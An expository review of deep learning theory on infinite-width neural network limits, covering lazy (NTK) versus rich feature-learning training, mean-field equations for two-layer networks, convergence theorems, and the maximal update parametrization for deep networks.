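# Infinite-width limits in which neural networks learn features: mean-field theory and the maximal update parametrization

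## Width, scaling and what it means for a network to learn features

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights connect layers of simple units called neurons. The network's width is the number n of neurons in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). Large networks have too many neurons to follow individually, so theorists study what happens as the width goes to infinity. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the ideal gas law, which is derived for an infinite number of molecules but still describes a real parcel of gas accurately.

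A neural network can have different infinite-width limits, depending on how strongly the designer scales down its output as the network widens. In one limit, the hidden layers respond to any given input just as they did before training. In others, training changes these responses, which is called "learning features".

### A two-layer network and its scaling

The simplest network that shows the effect has one hidden layer. People call it a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights. Its output for an input x, which is a list of numbers, is

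f(x) = n^(-s) Σ a_i φ(w_i·x),

where the sum runs over the n neurons. Neuron i multiplies x by its incoming weights w_i, applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, and adds the result to the output with weight a_i. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The value φ(w_i·x) is the neuron's activation on x, and the n activations together are the hidden layer's representation of x.

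The exponent s sets how strongly the network scales down its output as the width n grows. The network divides the sum by √n at s = 1/2 and by n at s = 1. A rule like this, which sets how initial weight sizes, output multipliers and learning rates change with width, is called a parametrization.

The initial weights are random and independent, with mean zero and a size of about one at every width. Gradient descent then compares f(x) with the correct answer y and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For the squared error ½(y − f(x))², one step on the example (x, y) adds

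η n^(-s) (y − f(x)) φ(w_i·x) to a_i, and

η n^(-s) (y − f(x)) a_i φ'(w_i·x) x to w_i,

where η is the learning rate and φ' is the slope of φ. Everything here is of order one except the factor η n^(-s), so each neuron moves by about η n^(-s).

Each neuron's weights change by η n^(-s), and the network multiplies the neuron's contribution to the output by another n^(-s), so that contribution changes by about η n^(-2s). Because all n neurons change to reduce the same error, their contributions add up instead of cancelling, and the output changes by about η n^(1-2s). For training to be useful, the output change must be of order one at any width, which requires a learning rate of order n^(2s-1). Each neuron's weights then change by n^(2s-1) × n^(-s) = n^(s-1).

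For a network with 10,000 neurons, the rough sizes are these:

| | s = 1/2 | s = 3/4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate needed | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Movement of each neuron | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The small movements at s = 1/2 still change the output, because 10,000 contributions that each change by 0.0001 add up to one. Before training, the weights have random signs, so their contributions mostly cancel and a sum of n such terms has a size of only about √n. Microsoft's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* centres its explanation on this contrast. Random weights are independent of the activations they multiply, whereas gradient updates are correlated with them, which makes the effect of the updates larger by a factor of √n.

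The estimate is informal, but Yu and Spiliopoulos (2020), in *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions*, prove a version of it for smooth, bounded φ and a fixed dataset. They use a learning rate of order n^(2s-2) and a number of steps proportional to n, which gives the same total of n^(2s-1). For 1/2 < s < 1, the distribution of the neurons' weights stays at its initial value in the limit, and at finite width it shifts by an amount of order n^(s-1). The shift remains nonzero in the limit only at s = 1, the mean-field case, which describes the hidden layer as a moving distribution of neurons. In their experiments on two standard image datasets, test accuracy rose steadily as s went from 1/2 to 1.

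### Kernels, and why one limit freezes features

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs as a layer or a network represents them. For a hidden layer, one such kernel multiplies each neuron's activation on x by its activation on x' and adds up the products. Kernel regression uses a kernel to predict the answer for a new input from its similarities to the training examples, with coefficients fitted to the training answers.

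The kernel that matters for gradient descent is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). To compute it, one takes the derivative of f(x) and the derivative of f(x') with respect to each weight, multiplies the two, and sums over all the weights. For the two-layer network this gives

K(x, x') = n^(-2s) Σ [φ(w_i·x) φ(w_i·x') + a_i² φ'(w_i·x) φ'(w_i·x') (x·x')].

After a small step on the example (x, y), the output on another input x' changes by η K(x, x') (y − f(x)). The kernel K therefore measures how much a correction on one example changes the output on another.

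K depends on the current weights, but it barely changes if every neuron moves by 0.01. At s = 1/2, the change in K goes to zero as n goes to infinity. The network then behaves like its linearization, which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in x, and training it on squared error amounts to regression with a kernel fixed by the random initial weights. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, traces this limit, called the NTK limit, to work by Jacot and colleagues in 2018.

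The network loses the ability to adapt its measure of similarity between inputs to the task. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) gives the limiting kernel explicitly for ReLU neurons whose initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction. This kernel depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. If the correct answer depends on just one of a hundred input coordinates, the kernel gives that coordinate no more weight than the others, and training does not change this. With enough data, regression can still find the answer, but without a better representation.

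### One multiplier, two kinds of training

Chizat and colleagues introduced the word "lazy" for training in which hidden representations barely move. Training in which the representations change substantially is called "rich". Their main claim was that the scale of the output, rather than great width, makes training lazy, and that a small network can be lazy too.

In the demonstration, a student network learns to imitate a fixed teacher network with three hidden neurons. The inputs are two-dimensional, so each teacher neuron can be drawn as a direction on paper, and the features the student should find are known. The original student had 20 neurons and 15 training examples, and the size of its initial weights was varied. With ReLU neurons, multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the output by λ², so a larger initialization has the same effect as a larger output multiplier.

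Simon and colleagues reproduce the experiment with an explicit multiplier α, using a student with 200 neurons that computes (α/n) Σ a_i ReLU(w_i·x). At α = 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. At α = 30, the weights hardly move, although the error still falls. In the original experiment, both the lazy and the rich student reached a training error near zero, so they could not be distinguished by how well they fitted the training examples.

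The earlier estimate explains the difference. With the extra factor α, each neuron has to move by about 1/α to change the output by one, which is roughly 0.03 at α = 30 and 10 at α = 0.1. A movement of 10 is far too large for a first-order estimate to be accurate, but the weights do have to grow a great deal. Both students divide by n, so the 1/n rule alone does not make a finite network rich. At α = 30 and n = 200, the whole prefactor is 0.15, about twice the 0.07 that the 1/√n rule would give.

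Lazy training generalized worse in these experiments. With 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 neurons, the student's error on new inputs rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearized model. Chizat and colleagues also compared standard and linearized versions of two widened image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Linearizing lowered test accuracy from 89.7% to 61.7% for one network (VGG-11) and from 91.0% to 56.7% for the other (a ResNet). Some of this gap has little to do with features. The linearized networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their own training images correctly, which the researchers attribute to poor numerical conditioning, and they cite a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4% on test images.

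Real networks have finite width, and their behaviour varies smoothly between lazy and rich. Karkada derives this non-rigorously for a three-layer linear network. If the output must change at a rate independent of width and every layer must contribute, the only free choice is the size of the updates to the hidden representation. This choice ranges from the lazy NTK limit to the maximal update parametrization (µP), which keeps every layer of a deep network learning. A sharp break appears only at infinite width, where µP is on one side and every other choice gives lazy training.

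### What "features" can mean

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature, and a result about one of them can easily pass for a result about another.

The theorems use the weakest meaning of feature learning. A network learns features if its hidden activations on a given input change during training by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. Simon and colleagues note that researchers dispute the definition but all accept this as the minimum. The condition covers only the size of the change, not whether it is useful. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) describe a network whose representation changed although it learned nothing useful. They trained it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a negligible learning rate and a strong weight decay, which shrinks all the weights towards zero. After 200 passes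 through the data, its accuracy was 10%, no better than chance, but the similarity between its current and initial kernels had fallen from 1.0 to 0.20.

Learned features can also be described by the trained layer's kernel, which measures how similarly the layer represents any two inputs. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines the two regimes by the NTK, calling training lazy when this kernel stays constant and rich when it does not. The kernel of the last hidden layer is easier to interpret in terms of features. Nam and colleagues decompose it into eigenfunctions, which are functions of the input ranked by how strongly the layer expresses them. Regression on that layer favours the highest-ranked functions. In the ideal rich case, the layer keeps only about as many of these functions as the network has outputs.

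A kernel is much more specific than the statement that activations moved, but it does not identify what single neurons do. Rotating the whole vector of activations changes what individual neurons respond to but preserves every similarity. There are also other ways to summarize a representation. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that the labels "lazy" and "rich" are too coarse, and measures how well the activations for different classes can be separated geometrically.

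Finally, interpretable features are properties of the input that people can understand and that the network represents internally, such as a passage being in French or a photograph containing a wheel. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, usually mean something like this by "features". There is no agreed formal definition. Simon and colleagues list finding one as an open problem and describe the lazy/rich picture as more precise but "less semantically-meaningful".

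A change in the geometry of a network's representations can match a distinction that people recognise. Microsoft gives an example from Word2Vec, a method that represents words as vectors. The vectors for American cities and states look random in the NTK limit, but the two groups separate clearly in the feature-learning limit, more so than in a network of width 64. However, the researchers knew which two groups of words to plot, and a kernel does not include such labels.

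### From features to behaviour

How a network behaves, especially on inputs that differ from its training data, is a separate question. Two experiments suggest that richness can improve or worsen this behaviour.

In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks had to judge whether two symbols were the same or different. Rich networks learned the general rule by developing weights that compare the two symbols, and they reached the best attainable test accuracy once training had covered enough symbols. Lazy networks relied on statistical associations, needed far more data, and were sensitive to input dimension.

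Nam and colleagues got the opposite result with altered MNIST images. In the training images, the first ten pixels encoded the correct digit, so a network could use either those pixels or the handwriting. In the test images, those pixels encoded a random digit. A fully trained, rich network relied on the ten pixels and did poorly. A lazy network, in which only the last layer had trained, used the whole image and did better. The rich network had learned features in every technical sense, but they were the wrong ones for the test, and nothing in the training data indicated this.

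A theory would therefore have to predict more than the fact that representations change. Simon and colleagues distinguish a physics, a biology and a psychology of neural networks. The psychology covers capabilities, personality and goals, and they place it farthest from their own mathematical programme. The forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* is otherwise positive about mean-field theory and its extension to deep networks, but it says that a theory of "what particular features get learned" is still far from established.

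The feature-learning limits guarantee that activations change during training. It is less obvious whether they also determine the kernel each layer ends with, which properties of the input a large trained network represents, and how the network behaves on inputs unlike any it trained on.

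## Theorems on two-layer networks: neurons as a moving distribution

When a two-layer network divides its output by its width n, training moves every neuron by an order-one amount, and the linearization behind the NTK limit no longer applies. The output is an average over the neurons, so it depends only on what share of them has which weights. At infinite width, these shares form a probability distribution, which changes during training according to a single equation.

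### From n neurons to one equation

Write θ = (a, w) for all the weights of one neuron, and h(x; θ) = a φ(w·x) for its contribution to the output. The network is then

f(x) = (1/n) Σ h(x; θ_i).

Now picture each neuron as a point of mass 1/n in the space of possible weights. These n points make up the network's empirical distribution ρ, and the average over neurons is an integral over ρ:

f(x) = ∫ h(x; θ) ρ(dθ).

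This step is exact. When ρ is continuous, the same formula describes a network with infinitely many neurons.

The mean squared error L = ½ E[(y − f(x))²], where E averages over the data, now depends only on ρ. Multiplying out the square gives

L(ρ) = ½ E[y²] + ∫ V(θ) ρ(dθ) + ½ ∫∫ U(θ, θ') ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ'),

with V(θ) = −E[y h(x; θ)] and U(θ, θ') = E[h(x; θ) h(x; θ')].

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare the neurons to a gas of particles. V is low where a neuron's contribution agrees with the correct answers, so it draws neurons there. U is high for two neurons that contribute the same thing, so it pushes them apart. Together they give the potential that acts on each neuron:

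Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ') ρ(dθ') = E[(f(x) − y) h(x; θ)].

The last expression is the correlation between the network's current error and the contribution of a neuron with weights θ.

The derivative of L with respect to θ_i is (1/n) ∇Ψ(θ_i; ρ). The mean-field scaling uses a learning rate proportional to n, which cancels the 1/n. With very small steps, each neuron therefore moves downhill on Ψ:

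dθ_i/dt = −∇Ψ(θ_i; ρ).

All the neurons move on the same landscape, and the landscape changes as they move.

It remains to turn the motion of the points into an equation for ρ. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, do this with a test function χ, which can be any smooth function of the weights. Its average over the neurons changes at the rate

d/dt ∫ χ dρ = (1/n) Σ ∇χ(θ_i)·dθ_i/dt = −∫ ∇χ·∇Ψ dρ.

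Integrating by parts gives the continuity equation

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ(θ; ρ)).

A fluid with velocity −∇Ψ obeys the same equation. The mass in any region changes only by flowing across the region's boundary.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's derivation holds at any width if training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Width affects only the starting point. A real network starts from n random points, while the limit starts from the full distribution they were drawn from. Whether the limit describes a real network therefore depends on how strongly the equation amplifies this small initial difference.

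The neural tangent kernel, multiplied by the learning rate's factor of n, is also an average over the neurons, K(x, x') = ∫ ∇h(x; θ)·∇h(x'; θ) ρ(dθ), so it changes as ρ moves.

### Wasserstein gradient flow

The network's output is linear in ρ and the squared error is convex in the output, so L is a convex function of ρ. If training could mix ρ with any better distribution, the error would fall to its minimum.

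Gradient descent cannot blend distributions in this way because neurons move continuously and cannot jump. Mei and colleagues call this constraint local mass conservation. For example, if the neurons form two clumps, the share in each stays fixed while the clumps remain apart.

The Wasserstein distance builds this constraint into the geometry. It measures how far apart two distributions are by the cheapest way to transport the mass of one into the shape of the other, where moving a unit of mass over a distance r costs r². (The distance is the square root of the total cost.) In each short time step Δt, the continuity equation approximately moves ρ to the distribution ρ' that minimizes

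L(ρ') + W(ρ', ρ)² / (2Δt),

where W is the Wasserstein distance. A Wasserstein gradient flow is thus steepest descent on the error, with the size of a step measured by how far the neurons have to travel.

This kind of descent can stop before it reaches a global minimum. It stops when ∇Ψ is zero at every θ where there are neurons, but a global minimum also requires Ψ to take its lowest value over all θ at each of those points. Mei and colleagues constructed a case in which training fails for this kind of reason. A network with 800 neurons and an activation function that first falls and then rises had to tell apart two clouds of 320-dimensional points with the same centre but different spreads. Two runs differed only in the size of the initial weights, yet one ended with a low error and the other with a high one. The continuity equation predicted both error curves.

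### Four derivations in 2018

Four groups derived the limit in the spring of 2018. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, describe the other three efforts as independent. The four papers prove different results about the same equation.

Mei and colleagues gave an explicit error bound for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example. They assumed that SGD uses each example only once and that φ is bounded and smooth. If each neuron has D weights and the step size is at most 1/n, the gap between the network and the equation up to time T is at most about e^(CT) √(D/n), up to logarithmic factors, for some constant C. For a fixed T, the equation therefore approximates the network well when the width n is well above D. In their simulations with 800 neurons and 40-dimensional inputs, the histogram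 of weight lengths closely followed the predicted curve throughout training.

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, proved convergence to the equation without assuming that the network's gradients are bounded. They also proved that any fixed number of neurons become statistically independent as the width grows, a property called propagation of chaos. In the limit, the network as a whole is deterministic, even though its initial weights and the order of its training examples are random. As an illustration, they trained networks with 1,000 to 250,000 neurons on handwritten digits, and the histograms of output weights were nearly identical from 10,000 neurons upwards. This check is limited because the output weights do not show what the neurons respond to.

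Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden studied how a network of finite width n differs from the infinite-width limit. At any fixed time, the network's output differs from the limit by an amount of order n^(-1/2), as in the central limit theorem. Under further conditions, long training reduces the difference to order 1/n. They describe their arguments as formal and leave rigorous proofs to others, but the predicted scaling held in their experiments with inputs of up to 25 dimensions.

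For Chizat and Bach, the limit was mostly a step towards a theorem about where training ends.

### Global convergence

Chizat and Bach's theorem has three main conditions.

- **Homogeneity.** Scaling a neuron's weights must scale its contribution by a fixed power. For a ReLU neuron, doubling both a and w multiplies the contribution by four. For a neuron with a bounded, S-shaped activation function, it is enough that doubling a doubles the contribution.
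- **A spread-out initialization.** The initial distribution must leave no gaps. In the ReLU-like case, it has to separate a small sphere in weight space from a larger one around it, so that every continuous path between the two passes through it. A uniform distribution on a sphere in between does this, but a finite set of points never can.
- **Convergence.** The distribution must settle down as training continues. Chizat and Bach assume this, because they could not rule out the alternative under interesting conditions. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden make the same assumption, and mention that some weights might run off to infinity.

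If these conditions and some technical ones hold, the final distribution is a global minimizer of the loss. The theorem covers convex losses in general, including the squared error. The infinite-width and infinite-training-time limits can also be taken in either order.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden's version of the argument shows why the first two conditions matter. The potential has the form Ψ = a g(w), where g(w) = E[(f(x) − y) φ(w·x)] is the correlation between the error and the activation of a neuron with incoming weights w. Suppose training settles at a distribution that is not optimal. Then g is zero at the incoming weights of every remaining neuron, but nonzero at some weights that no neuron has. Say g has a positive peak at one such point u.

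The initial distribution had no gaps, and a continuous flow cannot create one in finite time. At every finite time there are therefore still some neurons near u, although perhaps very few. They obey

da/dt = −g(w) and dw/dt = −a ∇g(w).

Since g is positive near u, their output weights a keep falling and eventually become negative. The second equation then moves these neurons uphill on g, towards u. They stay there while a keeps falling, which contradicts the assumption that the distribution had settled without them. The distribution therefore cannot settle while it lacks an activation that would reduce the error.

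Chizat and Bach call their results non-quantitative, and the argument does not show how long this takes or how many neurons it needs. The theorem also does not involve the number of training examples. If the loss is an average over a training set, the conclusion concerns only the error on that set. The gradient flow is not well defined for the usual ReLU network, because ReLU has a kink at zero, so their ReLU result uses a smoother parametrization of the same functions.

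Global convergence also does not by itself show that learning features helps. Chizat and Bach acknowledge that a similar guarantee is much easier to prove for a network whose incoming weights cover the whole space and stay fixed, because training only the output weights is a convex problem. The benefit appeared in their experiments, where training with moving neurons succeeded with only slightly more neurons than the simplest solution required. With fixed incoming weights, the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with dimension. In a two-dimensional example with a four-neuron teacher, a student with five neurons failed, and students with 10 and 100 neurons succeeded.

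### Adding noise: mean-field Langevin dynamics

A different route to global convergence adds random noise to the training. At every step, each neuron receives an independent Gaussian kick, with a variance proportional to a temperature τ, alongside weight decay of strength λ. The infinite-width limit of this procedure is called mean-field Langevin dynamics:

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ_λ) + τ ∇²ρ, where Ψ_λ(θ; ρ) = Ψ(θ; ρ) + ½λ|θ|².

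The extra term τ ∇²ρ spreads the neurons out, as heat spreads through a solid. The equation is still a Wasserstein gradient flow, but it now minimizes

F(ρ) = L(ρ) + ½λ ∫ |θ|² ρ(dθ) + τ ∫ ρ log ρ dθ.

The last term is the negative entropy of ρ, which is large when the neurons crowd together. It is strictly convex, whereas L is only convex. If two different distributions both minimized F, an equal mixture of them would have a lower F than either, which is impossible, so F has at most one minimizer.

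Noise also removes the false stopping points. Since ∇²ρ = ∇·(ρ ∇log ρ), the equation can be rewritten as

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇(Ψ_λ + τ log ρ)).

The flow can only stop if Ψ_λ + τ log ρ is constant wherever there are neurons. Diffusion puts at least a few neurons everywhere, so it must be constant over the whole weight space. Solving for ρ gives

ρ*(θ) ∝ exp(−Ψ_λ(θ; ρ*)/τ).

Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. It is an implicit formula, because the potential on the right-hand side depends on ρ* itself.

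Mei and colleagues proved that the noisy dynamics converge to this optimum, without the homogeneity and gap-free initialization that Chizat and Bach require. However, this optimum minimizes a different objective from the original loss. Their bound on the extra error is proportional to Dτ, so the temperature must be of order 1/D or lower to guarantee a good fit. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that as the noise goes to zero, any distribution that the noisy optima approach minimizes the original loss.

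Later work established how fast the dynamics converge. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) proves exponential convergence under a uniform log-Sobolev inequality, an assumption that *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) also uses. Every ρ defines a potential, and that potential defines a Gibbs distribution p ∝ exp(−Ψ_λ/τ). The inequality requires a single constant c > 0 such that, for every ρ,

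KL(ρ‖p) ≤ (1/2c) ∫ |∇log(ρ/p)|² dρ,

where KL is the relative entropy, a measure of how much ρ differs from p. The integral on the right is proportional to the speed at which F falls, so the flow cannot stall while ρ is still far from p. The gap to the optimum then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2cτt).

This rate can be extremely slow. According to *Mirror Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025), theorists usually verify the inequality by treating the potential as a perturbation of the weight-decay term. That method gives a constant c that shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. With a temperature of order 1/D, the guaranteed training time can be exponential in D. Mei and colleagues expect a time of order e^(O(D)) in general, although they say that for some problems the time does not grow with D.

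### Short times or enormous widths?

The factor e^(CT) in Mei and colleagues' bound is a serious limitation. With C = 1 and T = 10, it multiplies the initial error by about 22,000. Because the error falls only as 1/√n, offsetting this factor takes about 500 million times as many neurons. The factor comes from a worst-case argument in which every small displacement of a neuron always grows at the fastest rate the equation allows. Mei and colleagues do not expect to improve on it in general, since some training problems are unstable.

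Many interesting problems need long training times. One is learning a single-index target, which depends on the input x only through its component along one direction v. A random direction in d dimensions has an overlap r of only about 1/√d with v. How fast a neuron turns towards v depends on the target's information exponent k, the degree of the lowest Hermite polynomial in the target. (Hermite polynomials are the standard building blocks for functions of Gaussian inputs.) While r is small, it grows roughly as dr/dt = r^(k−1), so the neuron needs time of order d^((k−2)/2). For k = 4 and d = 100, this is about 100 units of time, and e^100 is about 10^43.

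*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) showed that the worst case does not occur for such targets. (The paper appeared at the COLT 2025 conference as *Mean-Field Analysis of Polynomial-Width Two-Layer Neural Network Beyond Finite Time Horizon*.) Earlier bounds with a reasonable width covered only training times that stay constant or grow as log d. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023), for instance, covered times of order log d for certain polynomials of degree four. For noisy training, theorists had removed the exponential dependence on time from the approximation error, but Glasgow and colleagues point out that this dependence reappears in the running time.

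Their key observation is that a neuron is unstable only while it is moving fast. A small error in r grows at the rate (k−1) r^(k−2), which is the neuron's speed multiplied by (k−1)/r. As r goes from r_start to r_end, the error therefore grows by the factor (r_end/r_start)^(k−1), however long that takes. For a typical neuron this factor is at most about d^((k−1)/2), which for k = 4 and d = 100 is 1,000 instead of 10^43.

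Neurons can also pass errors on to one another through the interaction U, and a chain of such exchanges could still produce exponential growth. To exclude this, Glasgow and colleagues assume that displacing one neuron has little effect on the others on average, with a limit of order 1/T. The rest of their set-up is also restrictive:

- The incoming weights stay on the unit sphere, and the output weights are fixed.
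- The target is a network with finitely many teacher neurons, and its activation function is the same as the student's.
- Any student neuron close to a teacher neuron is drawn towards it, which damps small errors.
- The teacher neurons are interchangeable under the rotations that leave the problem unchanged, as they are when evenly spaced on a circle.

Under these and some technical conditions, the gap between the finite network and its limit is at most a polynomial in d and t, divided by the square root of the width or the number of examples, whichever is smaller. For single-index targets with Gaussian inputs and k ≥ 4, the conditions hold and the finite network provably learns the target, given further restrictions on the activation function.

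The theorem requires a width that is polynomial in d but impractically large, at least d^(13k), which is about 10^78 neurons for k = 4 and d = 32. In simulations with the same k and d, the squared gap between a network of width n and a much wider one fell in proportion to 1/n from the smallest width tested, 4,096. Glasgow and colleagues also ran tasks that violate their assumptions, looking for a target with a few relevant directions for which the approximation fails, but found none. They did not systematically vary d, so these runs do not establish how the required width grows with dimension.

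Their restriction to the sphere matters because, if the weights can grow freely, an infinitely wide network with homogeneous neurons can learn the target through a tiny fraction of neurons that happen to start unusually close to v and whose weights become enormous. For k = 4, Glasgow and colleagues estimate that this takes time of order √d, whereas a network of polynomial width needs time of order d. The fraction of suitable neurons is about e^(−√d), so at d = 10,000 no real network would contain one. Chizat and Bach's proof relies on the same kind of growth from very rare neurons. The infinite-width guarantee can therefore hold for a reason that does not apply to any network one could build.

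### A good solution, but made of which neurons?

All of these theorems concern the error of the function f, and many different distributions of neurons can produce the same f. For example, two ReLU neurons that point along v and −v can represent the linear function v·x exactly, as ReLU(v·x) − ReLU(−v·x). Pairs of neurons along the coordinate axes can represent the same function, though none of them points along v. Both networks have zero error, but their neurons respond to different properties of the input.

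Chizat and Bach's theorem guarantees that training reaches a minimizer but doesn't specify which one. Mean-field Langevin dynamics has a unique optimum, so in principle the equation for ρ* determines the share of neurons with any given weights. But ρ* is the optimum of an objective that rewards spreading neurons out, and finding it requires solving the equation for each task.

Even when the solution is explicit, no individual neurons may stand out. Mei and colleagues' simplest task has two clouds of points that differ only in spread. If the difference in spread is not too large, the best distribution of neurons is uniform over a sphere, so every direction is equally represented.

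In Glasgow and colleagues' single-index theorem, the neurons gather around v and −v because the target is a single neuron of the same type as the student's. Their simulations include a target that mixes two Hermite polynomials in different proportions from the student's activation function. The theorem does not cover this case, and Glasgow and colleagues do not expect the best distribution to consist of finitely many kinds of neuron. The wide networks still agreed with one another.

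## Theorems on deep networks: which scalings keep every layer learning

Dividing the output by the width n keeps the neurons of a two-layer network moving during training, but doing the same in every layer of a deeper network makes the signal too small before training starts. Each neuron in the second hidden layer adds up n activations multiplied by random weights. This sum is of order √n, so dividing it by n gives a value of order 1/√n. At a width of 10,000, every such layer would shrink the signal by a factor of 100. Yang and Hu (2020) point out in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that a deep network with initial weights this small stays at its initial function in the infinite-width limit.

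Different layers therefore need different scalings. Yang and Hu classified a broad family of scalings and found exactly one that makes every layer learn as much as it can while keeping every quantity bounded as width grows.

### abc-parametrizations

The theorems concern a multilayer perceptron with L hidden layers of width n, where every neuron receives the activations of all neurons in the previous layer. The matrix W_1 connects the input, whose dimension is fixed, to the first hidden layer. The n × n matrices W_2 to W_L connect hidden layers, and W_(L+1) produces the output. Each hidden layer multiplies its incoming activations by its matrix to get the preactivations, then applies the nonlinear function φ.

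An abc-parametrization fixes how three things depend on the width:

- the multiplier: W_l = n^(-a_l) w_l, where w_l holds the numbers that training adjusts;
- the initialization: the entries of w_l start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance n^(-2b_l);
- the learning rate: η n^(-c), where η is the same at every width.

All layers share the exponent c, but the multipliers give each layer its own effective learning rate. The gradient with respect to w_l contains a factor n^(-a_l), and the change in w_l is multiplied by the same factor again to give the change in W_l. The matrix W_l therefore changes as if its learning rate were η n^(-c-2a_l).

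The family includes the usual choices. For a two-layer network, the mean-field scaling has a = 1 for the output weights, a = 0 for the input weights, b = 0 for both, and c = −1. The standard parametrization (SP), the default in common software, has no multipliers and uses one learning rate for all layers. It initializes each neuron's incoming weights with variance 1/n, where n is the neuron's number of inputs.

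### Features or a fixed kernel

Yang and Hu call a parametrization stable if activations are of order one at initialization and neither the activations nor the output grows with width, at initialization or during training. They call it nontrivial if training changes the network's output in the infinite-width limit.

The key quantity is how far the hidden activations move. One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a single example changes W_l by a multiple of

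η n^(-c-2a_l) g xᵀ,

where x is the vector of incoming activations and g is the derivative of the output with respect to the layer's preactivations. When the network next processes a similar input, this matrix multiplies a vector close to x. The product xᵀx adds up n positive terms, so the preactivations change by about n^(1-c-2a_l) times g. The entries of g are about as large as the output weights. If those have size n^(-q), the change has size n^(-r_l), with

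r_l = q + c + 2a_l − 1.

The exponent for the input layer omits the −1, because the input has a fixed number of coordinates. The smallest of these exponents, r, determines how much the last hidden layer changes, because later layers pass on changes from earlier ones.

Stability requires r to be at least zero. Yang and Hu's dichotomy theorem shows that a network with any stable, nontrivial abc-parametrization can learn features if r = 0, while its output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel if r > 0. The NTK parametrization and SP with the largest stable learning rate both have r = 1/2.

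This result does not follow from the definitions alone, because a two-layer linear network that trains only its incoming weights both changes its activations and follows a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu exclude such cases by assuming that φ is either tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU. The theorem also rules out intermediate limits, so no stable abc-parametrization leads to, for example, the NTK with a second-order correction.

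Yang and Hu also prove that a nontrivial stable parametrization allows the activations of the last hidden layer to change in the limit if and only if it allows that layer's kernel to change. This strengthens the minimal definition of feature learning, which activations could in principle meet by merely rotating, without helping a new output layer trained on them. Under nontrivial stable parametrizations that allow neither change, pretraining on one task does not help with another in the limit, even if the whole network continues to train on the new task.

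The guarantee is still weak, because a parametrization counts as feature learning if the activations change for some training procedure, at some time and on some input. The theorem gives no information about which features a particular dataset produces. It also holds the number of training steps fixed while the width grows. In this setting, every feature-learning limit is deterministic, as for two-layer networks, and its output starts at zero.

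### Tensor Programs

Yang and Hu derived these limits with Tensor Programs, a method from Yang's earlier work. In a wide network, the n coordinates of any activation or gradient vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, both at initialization and during training. The method therefore replaces each vector x with a single random variable Z^x that has this distribution, and tracks how these variables depend on one another.

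A Tensor Program is a calculation built from three operations:

- multiplying a vector by a random matrix or by its transpose;
- applying a function to each coordinate separately;
- averaging over the coordinates.

These operations are enough to express a network's forward pass, its gradients, and every later step of SGD as one long calculation. By the master theorem, each average over coordinates converges to the corresponding expected value over the variables Z. In the feature-learning limits, the network's output is such an average, so its limit can be computed at any step.

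Multiplication by a random matrix W needs the most care. If the entries of W have variance 1/n and x is independent of W, the coordinates of Wx are approximately Gaussian. Training destroys this independence, because the gradients pass backwards through the transpose Wᵀ and then change the activations that W multiplies. Suppose x contains a term Wᵀz for some earlier vector z. Coordinate α of WWᵀz is

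z_α Σ_β (W_αβ)² + (terms with products of different entries of W).

The n squares add up to about one, so the first part is z_α. The remaining terms add up to a Gaussian variable. In general, the method represents Wx as a Gaussian variable plus a combination of earlier vectors such as z.

A two-layer network has no n × n matrix, so this correction does not arise, and the rules give a discrete-time version of the mean-field equation.

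The method gives exact formulas, but evaluating them soon takes too much computation. Even if φ is a polynomial as simple as x², the formula for the output after t steps is a polynomial whose degree grows like 2^t, which is about a million after 20 steps.

### From the standard parametrization to µP

In SP, the output weights have size 1/√n, so by the estimate for r, one SGD step with learning rate n^(-c) changes the hidden preactivations by n^(1/2-c). Order-one changes would require c = 1/2. However, the change in each preactivation is proportional to the output weight of the same neuron, so the contributions to the output all have the same sign and add up to a change of n^(1-c). At c = 1/2, this change would grow like √n. Keeping the output bounded requires c = 1, and then the hidden preactivations change by only 1/√n.

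Yang and Hu fix this by dividing the output by √n and using a learning rate that does not depend on the width. The hidden layers then change by an order-one amount and the output stays bounded. The input layer still changes by only 1/n, so they also increase its effective learning rate by a factor of n. The result is the maximal update parametrization (µP).

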